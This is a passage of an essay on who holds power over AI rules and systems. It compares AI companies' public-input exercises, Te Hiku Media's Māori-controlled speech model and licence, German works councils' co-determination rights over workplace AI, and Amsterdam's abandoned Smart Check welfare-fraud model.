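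Anthropic also asked Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. About 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team behind the survey says it uses its research to change Claude's behaviour (Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*). The group surveyed was far larger than in 2023, but its members did not vote on any rules, and it did not include people who are affected by Claude but do not use it.

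### Where the two exercises fall on the scale

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants? | Anthropic and its partner, through a survey company | OpenAI |
| Who chose the question and the method? | Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI |
| Who could refuse the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Did the company owe reasons? | No, but it published many of its judgement calls | No, but it explained some refusals |
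| Did it repeat the exercise? | Not for the constitution of January 2026 | It ran a pilot beforehand and a follow-up study afterwards |

Both exercises were consultative on Sen and Nielsen's scale. For the experimental model, the 2023 vote came closer to the advisory step, because the researchers trained the model on whatever passed the threshold. Anthropic chose only one principle to use for Claude itself. The 2026 constitution was consultative for the invited experts but instructive for everyone else, because Anthropic announced it after writing it.

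Both companies were open about this. OpenAI called its survey an early-stage experiment and listed legitimacy among its limitations, and Anthropic described its findings as preliminary and imperfect. A company can learn a good deal from consultation, just as a fisheries agency can, but presenting consultation as shared control would be misleading.

### Advice without power

Critics often say that the company gets cheap advice and good publicity from such exercises while giving up nothing. Huang and colleagues cite a distinction between inclusion and participation from a 2022 paper by Abeba Birhane and others. AI companies include people's writing in their training data, for example, but this gives the writers no say over the model. A survey can likewise collect people's opinions without giving them a say. Paying people for their time makes the survey fairer, but the company still makes the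 decisions.

A participant in one of Anthropic's religious dialogues seems to have noticed the problem, telling Scientific American that everyone in the meeting was keen to listen but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". The magazine also quoted a critic, Véliz, who worried that religious language about AI could make honest conversation harder.

To their credit, both companies published their survey data, so other researchers can reuse the results or dispute the analysis. Anthropic also disclosed details that most organisations would have kept private, such as a staff disagreement over whether to remove duplicate statements. Much of the criticism of the 2023 exercise draws on what its organisers reported.

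Anthropic's new constitution is harder for the public to examine. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI says it wrote the Model Spec primarily for people. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the constitution was inaccessible to ordinary readers, it should have produced a version for them.

A second criticism is that both companies surveyed a broad public instead of the people most affected by particular uses. One of OpenAI's questions was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and participants disagreed over whether the answer should discuss Islam. Few people in rural Senegal read English, so the survey's language requirement probably excluded nearly everyone with direct experience of the subject.

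Anthropic considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a national sample as a reasonable and manageable first step. One advantage of this choice is that nobody can campaign for a place in a sample that a survey company selects, whereas on Lake Victoria boat owners paid people's registration fees to win their votes. For general rules that affect hundreds of millions of users, a sample may well be fairer than a panel of whichever groups organise best.

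A random sample can represent opinion, but its members disperse once the survey ends and cannot bargain. When Anthropic adopted one principle and left out the others, the 1,002 participants had no chair, staff or lawyer to ask why. Alaska's whalers, by contrast, formed a commission that could hire experts, negotiate with NOAA and return to the International Whaling Commission year after year.

The vote was also narrow in scope. Participants could ask for a respectful chatbot, but they could not decide which organisations might use it or for what. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their work could do harm if it distracted from public input into a company's organisation and governance.

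### Why developers keep the final decision

Safety is the developers' best argument for keeping the final say. OpenAI says that public proposals to change a rule are less likely to succeed the higher the rule's authority in the Spec, and the highest rules cover serious harms such as help with weapons. A survey participant may be unable to judge how dangerous an answer is, and a mistake could hurt people who never agreed to take the risk. But this mostly justifies a veto over dangerous changes, and is a weak reason for the company to also have the last word on how blunt or cautious a model is by default.

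The second argument concerns coherence, because people who vote on statements one at a time can easily approve rules that conflict. Huang and colleagues did not address how to settle such trade-offs. OpenAI wants its rules to be consistent with one another and with its intentions for the model. Anthropic now thinks that models generalise better from explained principles than from a list of separate rules. Somebody therefore has to edit the whole document, but the editor does not need the power to discard what the public decides. Participants could, for instance, review the edited text before it takes effect.

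The difficulty of training models also gives the developer an advantage. Early versions of both models in the 2023 experiment apologised for harmful answers when a user had only typed "hey", because the training data rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. An outside group with authority over the constitution would need its own experts, as Washington's tribes did, or it would have to rely on the developer's account of what training could achieve.

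Legal responsibility is less prominent in the companies' accounts of these exercises, but it matters to them. OpenAI names maintaining its "license to operate" as one of the Spec's three goals, and its legal staff help shape the text. A company that could be sued over its model's answers has a reason to keep control of them, and the liability rules in the draft SAFE AI Act would strengthen that reason. Survey participants share none of this liability. A group that wanted a binding say might have to accept some of the legal or financial risk.

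The documents also change quickly. *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, a commentary on the 2026 text, argues that it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend. This is sensible, but rules can stay easy to change when authority over them is shared. Washington's salmon managers open and close fishing at short notice, and their technical rulings during a season expire when the season ends.

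All these arguments are strongest for rules that apply to every user of a model and much weaker for a local decision, such as what the housing agency's model may tell tenants about an eviction notice. The agency controls that instruction, and neither company's exercise gave tenants a way to change it.

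## Te Hiku Media: a Māori community that keeps control of its language data

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes. Its staff trained their own speech recognition model for te reo Māori, the Māori language, on recordings of Māori speakers, so they did not have to ask a developer for a say over it. They decide who may use the recordings and the software, but they have no control over what other companies do with Māori speech from elsewhere.

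On a strict definition this is self-management, like the quotas that New York Bight trawler crews set among themselves. The government has paid for some of the work, but Te Hiku makes the decisions.

### 310 hours in ten days

Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke te reo fell from 90 percent to 12 percent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Schools had shamed and beaten children for speaking it. Te Hiku began broadcasting in the early 1990s to help revive the language and built up thousands of hours of tape, much of it recordings of elders who had grown up speaking te reo.

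Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted to put the archive online, since 84 percent of the five tribes' members live outside the region. The tribes agreed, but Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who runs the technical side, did not want to use Facebook or YouTube, because uploading the tapes would have let those companies use them as they liked. Te Hiku built its own platform instead. Companies such as Duolingo later sought similar recordings from Māori speakers for products they could sell to Māori, which Mahelona said was "just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

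Learners needed written transcripts to follow the tapes, and few people knew the language well enough to write them. A computer could help with the transcribing, but only after training on audio that people had already transcribed. Te Hiku therefore wrote sentences first and asked people to read them aloud, which beginners could do. It offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours of speech.

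Te Hiku's first model, trained on these recordings, was 86 percent accurate. NZ Herald (2024) reported 92 percent accuracy. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) also reported 92 percent in May 2026, along with 82 percent for bilingual speech.

Te Hiku was fortunate that about 71,000 people speak te reo very well. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has only around a dozen speakers left. Te Hiku's model is small, with 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1,550 million in the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, according to Duncan, Leoni and colleagues in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*. Te Hiku still depends on outsiders for its tools. It first used a model design from Mozilla and now uses software from Nvidia.

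### When language experts can stop a release

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 percent to 10 percent as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The 27 percent error rate is hard to reconcile with the first model's 86 percent accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different tests.

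One new version had a lower error rate because it lost less text when a second person began to speak. But it was worse at the local accent. People in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 words, and that the new one recovers 25 lost words but mangles 10 words with "wh":

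(100 − 25 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 8.5 percent

The error rate improves from 10 percent to 8.5, although the model now fails the people Te Hiku made it for.

Te Hiku's language specialists blocked the release. They were willing to overlook another fault, a confusion between "ko" and "kua", because either word would still be grammatical. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the model to write an "h" wherever the sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of speech with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. These additions fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

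Te Hiku's specialists could hold back a model because they worked for its developer, and they could use that power well because they had checked the training data themselves. None of the 1,002 people who voted on principles for Anthropic's chatbot could have held back a model.

### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It has written a kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence for each of its main tools. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other organisations' software use its speech recognition. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the uses this licence forbids. Te Hiku set out who should benefit in an account of its work, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022).

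| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who may use the service? | Anyone whose intentions fit Māori customs and values, after signing a legally binding agreement |
| What may they not do? | Surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else contrary to Māori data sovereignty principles |
| Who controls the service? | Te Hiku |
| Who controls the data that users put through it? | Whoever submitted the data, who may choose to share it to improve the service |
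| Who benefits? | The people the data came from, with any gains going back into reviving the language |
| Who may change the terms? | Te Hiku, which calls the licence a work in progress |

Without the ban on building collections, a company could run years of Māori radio through Te Hiku's software and train a rival model on the transcripts. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku Media's transcription tool, has a similar ban. Recordings made in Te Hiku's pronunciation app stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of shared recordings and may use them only for purposes that fit its values and help to revive the language.

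The licence's requirement to respect Māori values is broad, and Te Hiku decides who meets it. The data sovereignty principles make it somewhat more definite. The University of Auckland's *Māori data sovereignty* lists them as authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. But the licence has no neutral judge like the chair of Washington's Fisheries Advisory Board, so an applicant Te Hiku rejects can only ask again.

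According to Pulitzer Center, no other organisation had used the licence in 2022, and people doubted whether Te Hiku could enforce it. However, a New Zealand government team adopted it, with Te Hiku's permission, for material based on Māori knowledge (Service Innovation Lab's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*). Te Hiku has also accepted conditions on its use of other people's recordings. When Radio New Zealand shared some of its archive in 2024, the terms prohibited making money from access to it or reusing it for purposes that had not been agreed (RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024)).

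### The CARE principles and the right to withhold

Te Hiku's licence is one example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that an Indigenous people should govern how others collect, hold and use its data. The best-known general statement of this idea is the CARE principles, which The GovLab's *Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Governance* (2026) describes as a complement to an older set called FAIR. FAIR asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can be all of these and still do nothing for the people it came from, so CARE adds four requirements:

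- Collective benefit: the community as a whole should gain from its data. Te Hiku tries to ensure this by putting any gains back into the language.
- Authority to control: the community decides who may have the data and on what terms, as Te Hiku does through its licence.
- Responsibility: those who use the data must limit harm, get informed consent and answer to the community for what they do.
- Ethics: the community's rights and welfare come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned when they collected the data.

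Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognizes their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge. They may therefore withhold some of it from outsiders altogether, which is a stronger protection than a promise to handle it respectfully. This protection matters to people who have seen agencies reduce their knowledge to numbers and lines on a map, as happened to the Kluane elders.

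New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise a group's right to privacy, so communities have to find their own ways to control their data. Te Hiku uses contracts, while Āhau, a Māori technology company, uses encryption so that families can store their genealogies on their own devices without the company ever having a copy. Other communities attach digital labels stating their conditions to recordings that libraries already hold, but Kukutai notes that the labels are not legally enforceable. The Navajo Nation has stronger powers because its own review board controls all research on people within the Nation.

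Withholding data can also hurt the community. Te Hiku warned in 2022 that hiding knowledge from outsiders may also hide it from a people's own members, who then cannot pass it on. Jones and Mahelona expect to need the large technology companies eventually, because phones that support te reo would reach far more people than Te Hiku's own apps.

Even so, others have followed Te Hiku's approach. In 2026 a researcher named Keegan decided not to publicly release a Māori voice model and was discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians.

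### Whisper and the language outside the archive

OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in September 2022 and let anyone download it. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that the company had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2 percent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days.

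In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper on behalf of Te Hiku's language project. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build a model from the data and release it. Te Hiku says in its licences that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from free tools, so openness mainly helps people who already have those resources. This reasoning also responds to the defence that anyone, including Māori, may use Whisper free of charge.

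In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori about their data, then retraining Whisper without te reo and releasing it again. Someone pointed out in reply that this version of Whisper was English-only. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual versions, people could have kept using the copies they had already downloaded.

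Te Hiku could not have prevented any of this by guarding its archive more closely. Its licence binds only the people who sign it, and OpenAI could find Māori speech on the web without signing anything. The Cree of James Bay needed a government ban to keep outside trappers away, and New Zealand has no comparable law for Māori data.

If Te Hiku withholds good recordings, outside models may speak worse Māori. Developers often test speech models on FLEURS, a set of recordings. Duncan and colleagues found that its Māori section seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. The sentences were translations from Wikipedia with many grammatical mistakes, and one described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. A model could do well on this test and still teach learners bad Māori. Te Hiku made its own test, which includes four native speakers born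 before 1930, but cannot make other developers use it.

A tenants' association would face the same limit if it refused to let a developer train on its members' eviction notices. The refusal would protect members' privacy, and the association might offer access in exchange for better answers. But the housing agency's model, trained on other documents, would still give advice under the agency's instructions.

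Large models also make Māori dependent on overseas companies and governments. Te Manawahoukura's *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence* cites a US government directive to Anthropic as evidence that Māori control neither the tools nor the knowledge stored in them. It treats access to AI tools and sovereignty over data as separate issues, though they may have the same solution.

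### Who may write Indigenous values into AI rules

Some researchers want to include Indigenous values in general AI rules, which would also apply to models that no community built. *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026) proposes a framework based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and hózhó, a Navajo idea of balance and harmony. Common principles such as fairness and transparency mostly concern how a system treats people, but guardianship also covers land and water, so it gives regulators a reason to ask whether a very large model's benefits justify its environmental harm.

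Supporters of this approach also argue that ignoring local values is impractical. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that Google's plan for a data centre in Chile failed after widespread local protests, partly about water. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) go further than Ray and Ray, arguing that some Western ideas about knowledge exclude so many others that they cannot be a sufficient foundation for AI.

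Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Māori data who advises on AI projects, objected strongly to Ray and Ray's paper. He told Mongabay that it is a form of digital colonialism for engineers from outside Indigenous communities to write such frameworks. He also rejected the comparison between kaitiakitanga and hózhó, saying that treating them as two units of the same kind loses what is particular to each. Ray and Ray conceded that their proposals would remain theoretical until the communities had tested, criticised or refined them.

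Waatea News (2026) reported in March that Taiuru wanted New Zealand to build Indigenous perspectives into its national AI rules, and he fears that Māori will be left behind if they stay silent. His main objection is therefore to who writes Māori values into AI policy. Since 2025, Māori experts have had their own framework for AI in New Zealand's public service, published by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for the national forum of tribal leaders.

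His objection to comparison is harder to accept in full, because the CARE principles also generalise across many peoples. But Indigenous groups led the work on CARE, and the principles are mostly about who should decide, so each community can still apply its own values. Ray and Ray's framework is an attempt to state what the values themselves require, which outsiders can more easily get wrong.

Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, doubts that even a well-written framework would help. She told Mongabay that she could not see how anyone could translate knowledge built up over thousands of years into a technology that is still changing. She said AI might provide information about Indigenous communities, but "it will never be an extension of our existence".

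### An early attempt in the Philippines

Kalinga State University, in the northern Philippines, is working with outside researchers on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative. It is meant to let communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge, with the CARE principles as a guide. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by one of the researchers, calls the work an early-stage experiment and reports no results from Kalinga.

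The Philippine government is building a separate data repository on Indigenous peoples, organised around a 1997 law on their rights (GovInsider's *The Philippines maps its indigenous peoples' data*). The repository has a firmer legal basis than the Collaborative, but the state runs it.

The essay acknowledges that community control can be expensive and hard to sustain. In a related project in Malawi, travel, translation and payments to people who attend meetings cost more than typical AI development budgets allow. Short grants often fund such work, and a community's authority may lapse when the money runs out. The essay also cites a review of 80 projects that invited people to take part in AI design. Most had only consulted communities on narrow details, and even more ambitious projects often return control to the builders once the system is in use.

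## German works councils and Amsterdam welfare claimants: a say over systems in use

Te Hiku could set its own terms because it had built its own model. Most people affected by AI can't, because an employer or public office chooses the system for them. In Germany, employees elect works councils, which have a binding say over many of the systems an employer introduces. Welfare claimants in Amsterdam had only an advisory body when the city built a model to select applications to investigate. The city took some of that body's advice but rejected its main recommendation, to stop the project.

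### A right over anything that could monitor staff

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act lists the matters on which an employer needs the works council's agreement. One is technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation.

The Federal Labour Court interprets this more broadly than the wording suggests. A device only has to be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer*. Most workplace AI probably meets that test. For example, the law firm CMS points out in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that if Microsoft's Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, they show who said what. Even the employers' association Südwesttextil accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly require the council's agreement.

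The right is defensive. For instance, once an employer has decided to record working hours electronically, a council has a say in how it does so.

A 2021 amendment added AI to the Act in three places. Employers must tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures. The council's right to approve guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also applies when the employer uses AI to draft them. And a council that has to assess an AI system no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert, whose fees the employer pays.

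### From first notice to binding award

Suppose a private housing company in Germany wants its clerks to answer tenants' questions with the help of a model. The system would log every question under the clerk's name, and managers would like to use the log to compare clerks. A dispute would go through these steps:

1. The company tells the works council about the plan and hands over the necessary documents. It must consult the council early enough for objections to affect the plan.
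2. The council brings in an AI expert, after agreeing the details with the company. The expert must keep the company's secrets.
3. The two sides negotiate. They have to meet at least once a month and try in earnest to agree, and neither may take industrial action against the other. If they succeed, they sign a works agreement, which might allow the log but forbid comparisons between clerks.
4. If they fail, either side can call in a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both must accept the independent chair. If they can't agree on a chair or on the number of members, the labour court decides.
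5. The board hears both sides and votes, at first without the chair. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. With three members from each side, the chair can therefore settle the matter by four votes to three.
6. The board's award replaces the missing agreement and binds both sides. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court on the grounds that the board exceeded its powers.

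A side can't block the process by staying away, because the chair and the remaining members can decide without it. The company pays for the board, including the fees of the chair and any outside members. The company can cancel the resulting agreement with three months' notice, but the terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

This deadlock rule is much stronger than the one in the polar bear treaty, where the minister could substitute her own number. It resembles the arrangement at Washington's Fisheries Advisory Board, which also has an outside chair. On Sen and Nielsen's scale, the monitoring of staff is at the cooperative step.

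Delay probably also helps the council, since the company wants the system and can't introduce it without an agreement or an award. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns companies that these rights may significantly affect their timetables. Covington is a law firm that advises employers, so it has some reason to stress the risk.

A dispute can continue in court after a board issues its award. Two years after a Hamburg board issued an award on 6 April 2023, a regional labour court forbade the employer to carry it out. The Federal Labour Court then lifted that ban but rejected the rest of the employer's appeal (Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 23/25*). Such lawsuits can follow an award on any subject, but most AI products change within two years.

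The works council closest to the workers may not be the one entitled to negotiate. When a shop's works council objected to a headset system, the Federal Labour Court ruled that a higher-level council was responsible because the system necessarily reached beyond that branch, according to SHRM's *Headset System Monitoring Subject to Co-Determination*. Companies often introduce AI at all their sites at once, so the same rule could move many AI negotiations to head office.

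People who get their work through an app may have no local council. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that platform workers in an area can elect their own council only if it counts as an establishment, or an independent part of one. Benecke (2026) quotes the decision in a lecture on works councils. Software directs these workers more closely than it directs most others, but the company may have no local management for them to bargain with.

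### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court gave one of the first rulings on works councils and generative AI. A global medical technology manufacturer had let its staff use ChatGPT for work through private accounts at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an injunction to stop the use of ChatGPT and take down the guidelines (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

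The council relied on three of its rights under section 87, which cover rules of conduct, monitoring devices and health protection. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports that the court rejected all three claims. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. Loschelder stresses in *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) that the employer had not provided any AI system of its own.

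The ruling makes sense as a reading of a right about monitoring, but it oddly rewards employers for letting staff use private accounts for company business. Employers don't need the council's agreement for that, but they probably do if they buy accounts for staff and can see how they are used. Private accounts may well be worse for the staff, who pay for the service themselves.

The decision carries limited authority because it came from one lower court ruling on a request for an injunction, and Südwesttextil treats it as an exception. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) discusses the decision alongside a chatbot that the University of Hamburg provides to its own staff, a kind of system the judges did not have to consider. Separate laws cover public employees. The federal law has no special provisions on AI, and some observers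 want parliament to add them.

### How often councils use these powers

The best evidence comes from a 2025 telephone survey of 440 workplaces that have a works council, including interviews with 233 councils. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) report the results in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* and compare them with those of a similar survey in 2024.

About half the councils (53 percent) said management always or regularly involved them when it introduced new technology. Only 35 to 40 percent said the same about planning, when objections are easiest to act on. The Act requires employers to consult councils on plans, so many employers are probably breaking it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two "worlds", one where managers routinely cooperate and another where councils have to fight for rights the law already gives them. Councils in the second world have disputes with management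 over the length of pilots, outside experts, performance monitoring and data.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Councils that had used the right to a paid AI expert | 16% | 17% |
| Councils with a works agreement specifically on AI | 2% (4 councils) | 13% (31 councils) |
| Councils in workplaces with AI that got enough information from management to understand it | 25% | 37% |
| Councils in workplaces with AI that had enough advice from outside experts | 47% | 33% |
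| Councils in dispute with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

The number of AI agreements is rising quickly. Among the 160 workplaces surveyed in both years, it rose from 2 to 12, so the increase isn't just a result of surveying different companies. Councils and employers can work from published guides, such as *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026) from the digital industry association Bitkom and an annotated model agreement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum.

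The right to an expert has had less effect. Five in six councils had never used it, though only a third of councils in workplaces with AI thought they had enough outside advice. One possible reason is that employers have to pay for the expert only if the system counts as AI, which gives them an incentive to argue that it is ordinary software.

These figures probably overstate how much say German employees have. The survey left out workplaces without a council and those with fewer than 50 employees. It also favoured large workplaces in industries likely to use AI, and 62 percent of them had at least one AI application in regular use, compared with 36 percent of German companies generally, according to Bitkom.

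The survey is also weaker evidence about results than about procedure. It counted agreements but not conciliation awards, and it did not examine whether the agreements changed how a system worked. In the 2024 survey, staff accepted AI more readily where management involved them and their council. Supporters of co-management would predict this, but managers' good treatment of their staff may explain both the cooperation and the acceptance.

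### Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, news broke that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

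When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first check and flag fewer applications, with a higher share of them containing real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

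The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. City employees still made every decision on benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

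### Four ways to measure fairness

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several definitions, using results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
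| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By three of these measures the model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship. By the third measure it was harder on the Dutch, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The second and third measures are linked:

share of group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

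Dutch citizens: 0.346 × 0.396 = 13.7 percent

other applicants: 0.530 × 0.333 = 17.7 percent

As long as the model makes mistakes and flags one group more often than the other, these two measures can't both be equal across the groups. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unjustified investigation does real harm. That choice is reasonable, but it is a value judgement, and claimants were at least as well placed to make it as data scientists.

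The first model did badly by the city's measure, because people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which investigators had found a problem with a non-Western applicant and more to those in which they had found one with a Western applicant. Where investigators had found no problem, they did the reverse. This removed nearly all of the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

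### The claimants object

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare claimants and representatives of interest groups. The city government's rules establishing the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015) allowed it to give advice early in policymaking, whether or not anyone had asked, and required the city to keep it fully informed.

Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, including the data, the variables and the bias tests. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After two more meetings the council formally advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections:

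- Variables such as year of birth made the model discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put fraud at about 3 percent of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables in response to the first objection, but it did not accept the other two as reasons to stop. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group".

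This misses the council's argument about proportion. Even if the data scientists made the model's errors more equal, that would not show that the city needed to score every applicant. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a similar point and also warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women. The elected city council had even less say than the claimants. Its members first heard of the project in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

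### The pilot and its end

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. In earlier tests nothing had happened to the people the model flagged, but this time they could be investigated.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

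Part of the problem was that more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how often cases needed investigation. The city could have corrected for this by raising the score needed for a flag, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

Openresearch Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Neither account of the model's accuracy is very reliable, because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the two were not compared directly. But even the city's account reports that the bias test was inconclusive, so nobody could rule out that the model discriminated.

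In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project for that reason. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still gives the advantages the city expected before the pilot and leaves out the results.

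The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted 20 months after asking for it, but mainly because of the pilot. Openresearch Amsterdam credits citizens with a "crucial role" in the development phase, which is fair for the choice of variables. If the council had held a veto in March 2022, applicants would have been spared the pilot, but the project might also have ended before the city tested its caseworkers. The city has since gone back to those caseworkers, though its own tests found them biased, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

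### Binding right against advice

| | German works council | Amsterdam Participation Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the members? | Employees, elected by their colleagues | Claimants and representatives of interest groups |
| What could they see? | Any document they need for their duties, with an expert the employer pays for | A presentation of the model, its variables and its bias tests |
| What happened if the two sides disagreed? | A board with an independent chair decides | The city decided |
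| Could the other side abolish the body? | No | Yes |

The last difference soon mattered in Amsterdam, where the city council withdrew the Participation Council's founding rules in January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. This explanation did not concern Smart Check.

The Participation Council's successor has 6 to 12 members, and the city's executive appoints them and the chair. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) bars former Participation Council members from joining so that new people get a turn, but this excludes the people with experience of Smart Check. The new council gets more practical support, and the executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, though the executive still decides. A German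 employer, by contrast, can't pick the members of a works council or penalise them for their work on it.

The claimants could probably see more of the model than many German councils can. Amsterdam had built Smart Check itself and was unusually open about it. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code in 2023, the city handed it over at once. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for it to run, and it sent back totals. This took months, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results. A works council in that position could at least send its own expert to ask why.

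### Power over a deployer and power over a developer

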